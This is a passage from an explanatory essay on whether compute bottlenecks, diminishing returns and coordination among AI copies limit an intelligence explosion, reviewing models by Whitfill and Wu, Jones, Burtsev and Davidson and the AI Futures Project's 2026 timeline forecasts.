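Human and AI researchers both need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025) account for this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by replacing the number of researchers in the equation with a combination of labor and computing power. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If *σ* is above 1, enough labor can make up for a lack of chips, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the shortage of chips eventually stops progress from speeding up, however much labor there is.

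With a fixed supply of chips, the condition for an explosion depends on *σ*:

- If *σ* is above 1, λ must be larger than *β*, as before.
- If *σ* is exactly 1, labor's share of λ must be larger than *β*. If labor and computing matter equally, for example, λ must be more than twice *β*.
- If *σ* is below 1, *β* must be negative, meaning that ideas would have to get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

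One study estimated *σ*, which measures how easily labor can replace computing, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing between 2014 and 2024 as chips became cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, which suggests that labor can easily replace computing. When the study instead measured computing by the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor is useless without more of these experiments.

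Greenblatt and a reader of the slow corporations essay disagreed about this same choice of measure, and the data are too weak to settle it. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

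Anthropic's recent progress is better evidence against the strictest version of the limit. Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, points out in *Updates from METR report* that the company's progress roughly doubled although its training compute did not grow any faster. If METR is right that AI was the main cause, extra labor must help somewhat. Davidson finds it more plausible that compute will cap the pace of progress at several times today's, a claim that a doubling is too small to test.

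Scarce chips make the organization threshold easier to reach and less important. The formula that Greenblatt and Lifland's wheat example suggested, 2/(1/*L* + 1/*C*), is a case of this model with *σ* = 0.5. An AI workforce that supplies half as much labor as the human staff would still progress at two-thirds of the human pace, if running it didn't take many chips. But even with unlimited labor, it would progress only twice as fast as the humans. AI could therefore match a laboratory quite early without causing anything like an explosion.

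Tasks that AI can't do have a similar effect. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025), a small improvement in machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of research spending. If machines account for 30% of the budget, making them 10% better speeds up research by about 3%. As they improve at the same tasks, their share of spending falls, so further improvements help less. The share rises when machines take over more tasks, and at full automation a 1% improvement speeds up research by 1%. This supports treating full automation as an important threshold, even if the approach to it is gradual.

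The supply of chips can also grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads quickly enough.

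No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the date is best read as the point where the model stops working. But 5% is far below the field threshold. If the simulation is even roughly right, AI can start an explosion by taking over software research while only helping chipmakers and other suppliers, not outdoing them.

### How long fast growth can last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad questions whether machine intelligence could keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude, as an intelligence explosion requires. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence. One reason for doubt is that ideas usually get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer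 chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry greatly increased its research effort, while its productivity per unit of research fell eighteen-fold.

In the chip example, capacity doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort increased about eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings, which makes *r* about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but progress would have accelerated if better chips had increased the supply of researchers in proportion to capacity. The research equation already includes diminishing returns, and their existence doesn't show that they outweigh the feedback.

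Thorstad's argument about how long the growth has to last is stronger. In 1960, world population had been growing at an accelerating rate, and a well-known model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the population is now about eight billion. Similarly, an *r* measured over a few doublings might not hold over the next twenty.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how an explosion might start and then stop. He defines a reproduction number, *R*, like the one for an epidemic, which compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes further progress. The effects of an improvement grow from one generation of models to the next if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. As a method approaches its limits, *R* can fall below 1 again, which ends the explosion unless someone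 finds a better method.

*R* doesn't depend on AI reaching a particular level of ability, and people can remain part of the process. A laboratory could therefore reach an *R* above 1 before AI matches its best researcher, and before anyone notices an acceleration. It could also progress very quickly with *R* below 1 by buying more chips. This supports the view that no single comparison between AI and people determines when self-improvement takes off.

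*R* can also exceed 1 for a group of laboratories even when it is below 1 for each of them. Suppose a one-unit improvement at either of two laboratories causes 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but together they get 1.1 units of further improvement for each unit. This is a precise version of Hanson's point that the whole industry may be what matters, though companies weaken the effect when they keep their best methods secret.

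Nobody has yet measured *R* for a real laboratory, so Burtsev's model is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting dates.

### The latest forecasts

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (November 2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They now define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would prefer having AI and no human researchers to having a team of the world's best researchers without AI. That is a higher bar than the organization threshold, because no laboratory consists entirely of the world's best researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

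In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave separate forecasts for the automated coder, an easier milestone. The median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The group had expected slower progress three months earlier.

METR's report was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched this speedup, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods that extended recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

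| Source | Start of takeoff | Speed afterward | Assumption about teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 | One AI's research taste can guide a whole project |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Median dates for the automated coder from November 2027 to January 2030 | Very fast takeoffs less likely than in their previous model | The same |
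| Trammell, July 2026 | No date | Possibly much slower than standard models predict | Only a limited number of copies can work usefully at once |

The assumption about research taste comes from the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, which the later forecasts build on. The model measures an AI's research taste on the same scale as an individual researcher's. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, better taste is enough to make each doubling of AI capability quicker than the last, even without more chips or better coding. This amounts to assuming that copies of an AI lose little by all having the same taste. That is reasonable if research directions are hard to check and groups choose them no better than their best member, but too optimistic if a laboratory depends on people who disagree about what to try.

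The change between August and November came mostly from METR's estimate for one company, which outsiders can't easily check, and had nothing to do with teams. METR got a speedup of 1.4 when it included other companies' models. If that figure is right and AI accounts for 80% of it, the effect of AI is only about 1.3. Google DeepMind had also reported no significant speedup in October. The November forecast could still be right, but its dates are more likely to slip than the group's confidence suggests.

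Between December 2025 and August 2026, Lifland's median forecast for full coding automation moved from mid-2032 to January 2030. This change is as large as most of the delays in the example with 1,000 people. For now, uncertainty about how fast AI is improving affects the predicted start of takeoff at least as much as the choice of one researcher or a laboratory as the threshold.

### Starting later and going slower

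Davidson argues that METR's findings should change forecasts of when takeoff starts more than forecasts of how fast it goes. He considers them strong evidence that AI will soon automate all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He describes a feedback loop with three steps: better models supply more research labor, the labor increases total research effort, and the effort produces better models. AI's research labor has grown much faster than he expected, but he is less sure about the second step because chips may limit what that labor can do. He is also less confident of an intelligence explosion than Lifland and colleagues are.

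Suppose, with invented figures, that AI matches the best individual researcher at the start of 2028, when progress is already twice as fast as it was before AI helped. Progress will be five times as fast once copies of the AI can replace the whole laboratory.

| Scenario | Progress by the end of 2030, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Copies replace the laboratory immediately | 15 |
| Copies need 18 months to learn to work as a laboratory | 10.5 |
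| Copies replace the laboratory immediately, but scarce chips hold the pace to 2.5 times | 7.5 |

In this example, the limit on chips reduces progress more than the 18-month delay does, and the loss grows every year. If the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating, the delay matters even less in the long run, because it only shifts everything 18 months later.

Training time also affects the speed of takeoff more than when it starts. A better algorithm can't help with research until the company has trained a model that uses it. When Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added this step in August, very fast takeoffs became less likely in their forecast. In Burtsev's model, even unlimited research effort can't make the effects of an improvement grow by more than a factor of *R* in each development cycle. If *R* is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effects can grow at most 2.25-fold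 in a year. Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms could also shorten training runs, which could speed up the cycles.

Correlated errors among AI copies could affect both when takeoff starts and how fast it proceeds. If copies need better tools or more varied training before they can match a laboratory, takeoff starts later, but those improvements may also help much larger groups of copies work together. If developers instead pass the threshold by running a hundred times as many similar copies, takeoff starts sooner, but the errors remain correlated. Adding more copies would then help little, and progress would depend on making them faster or better.
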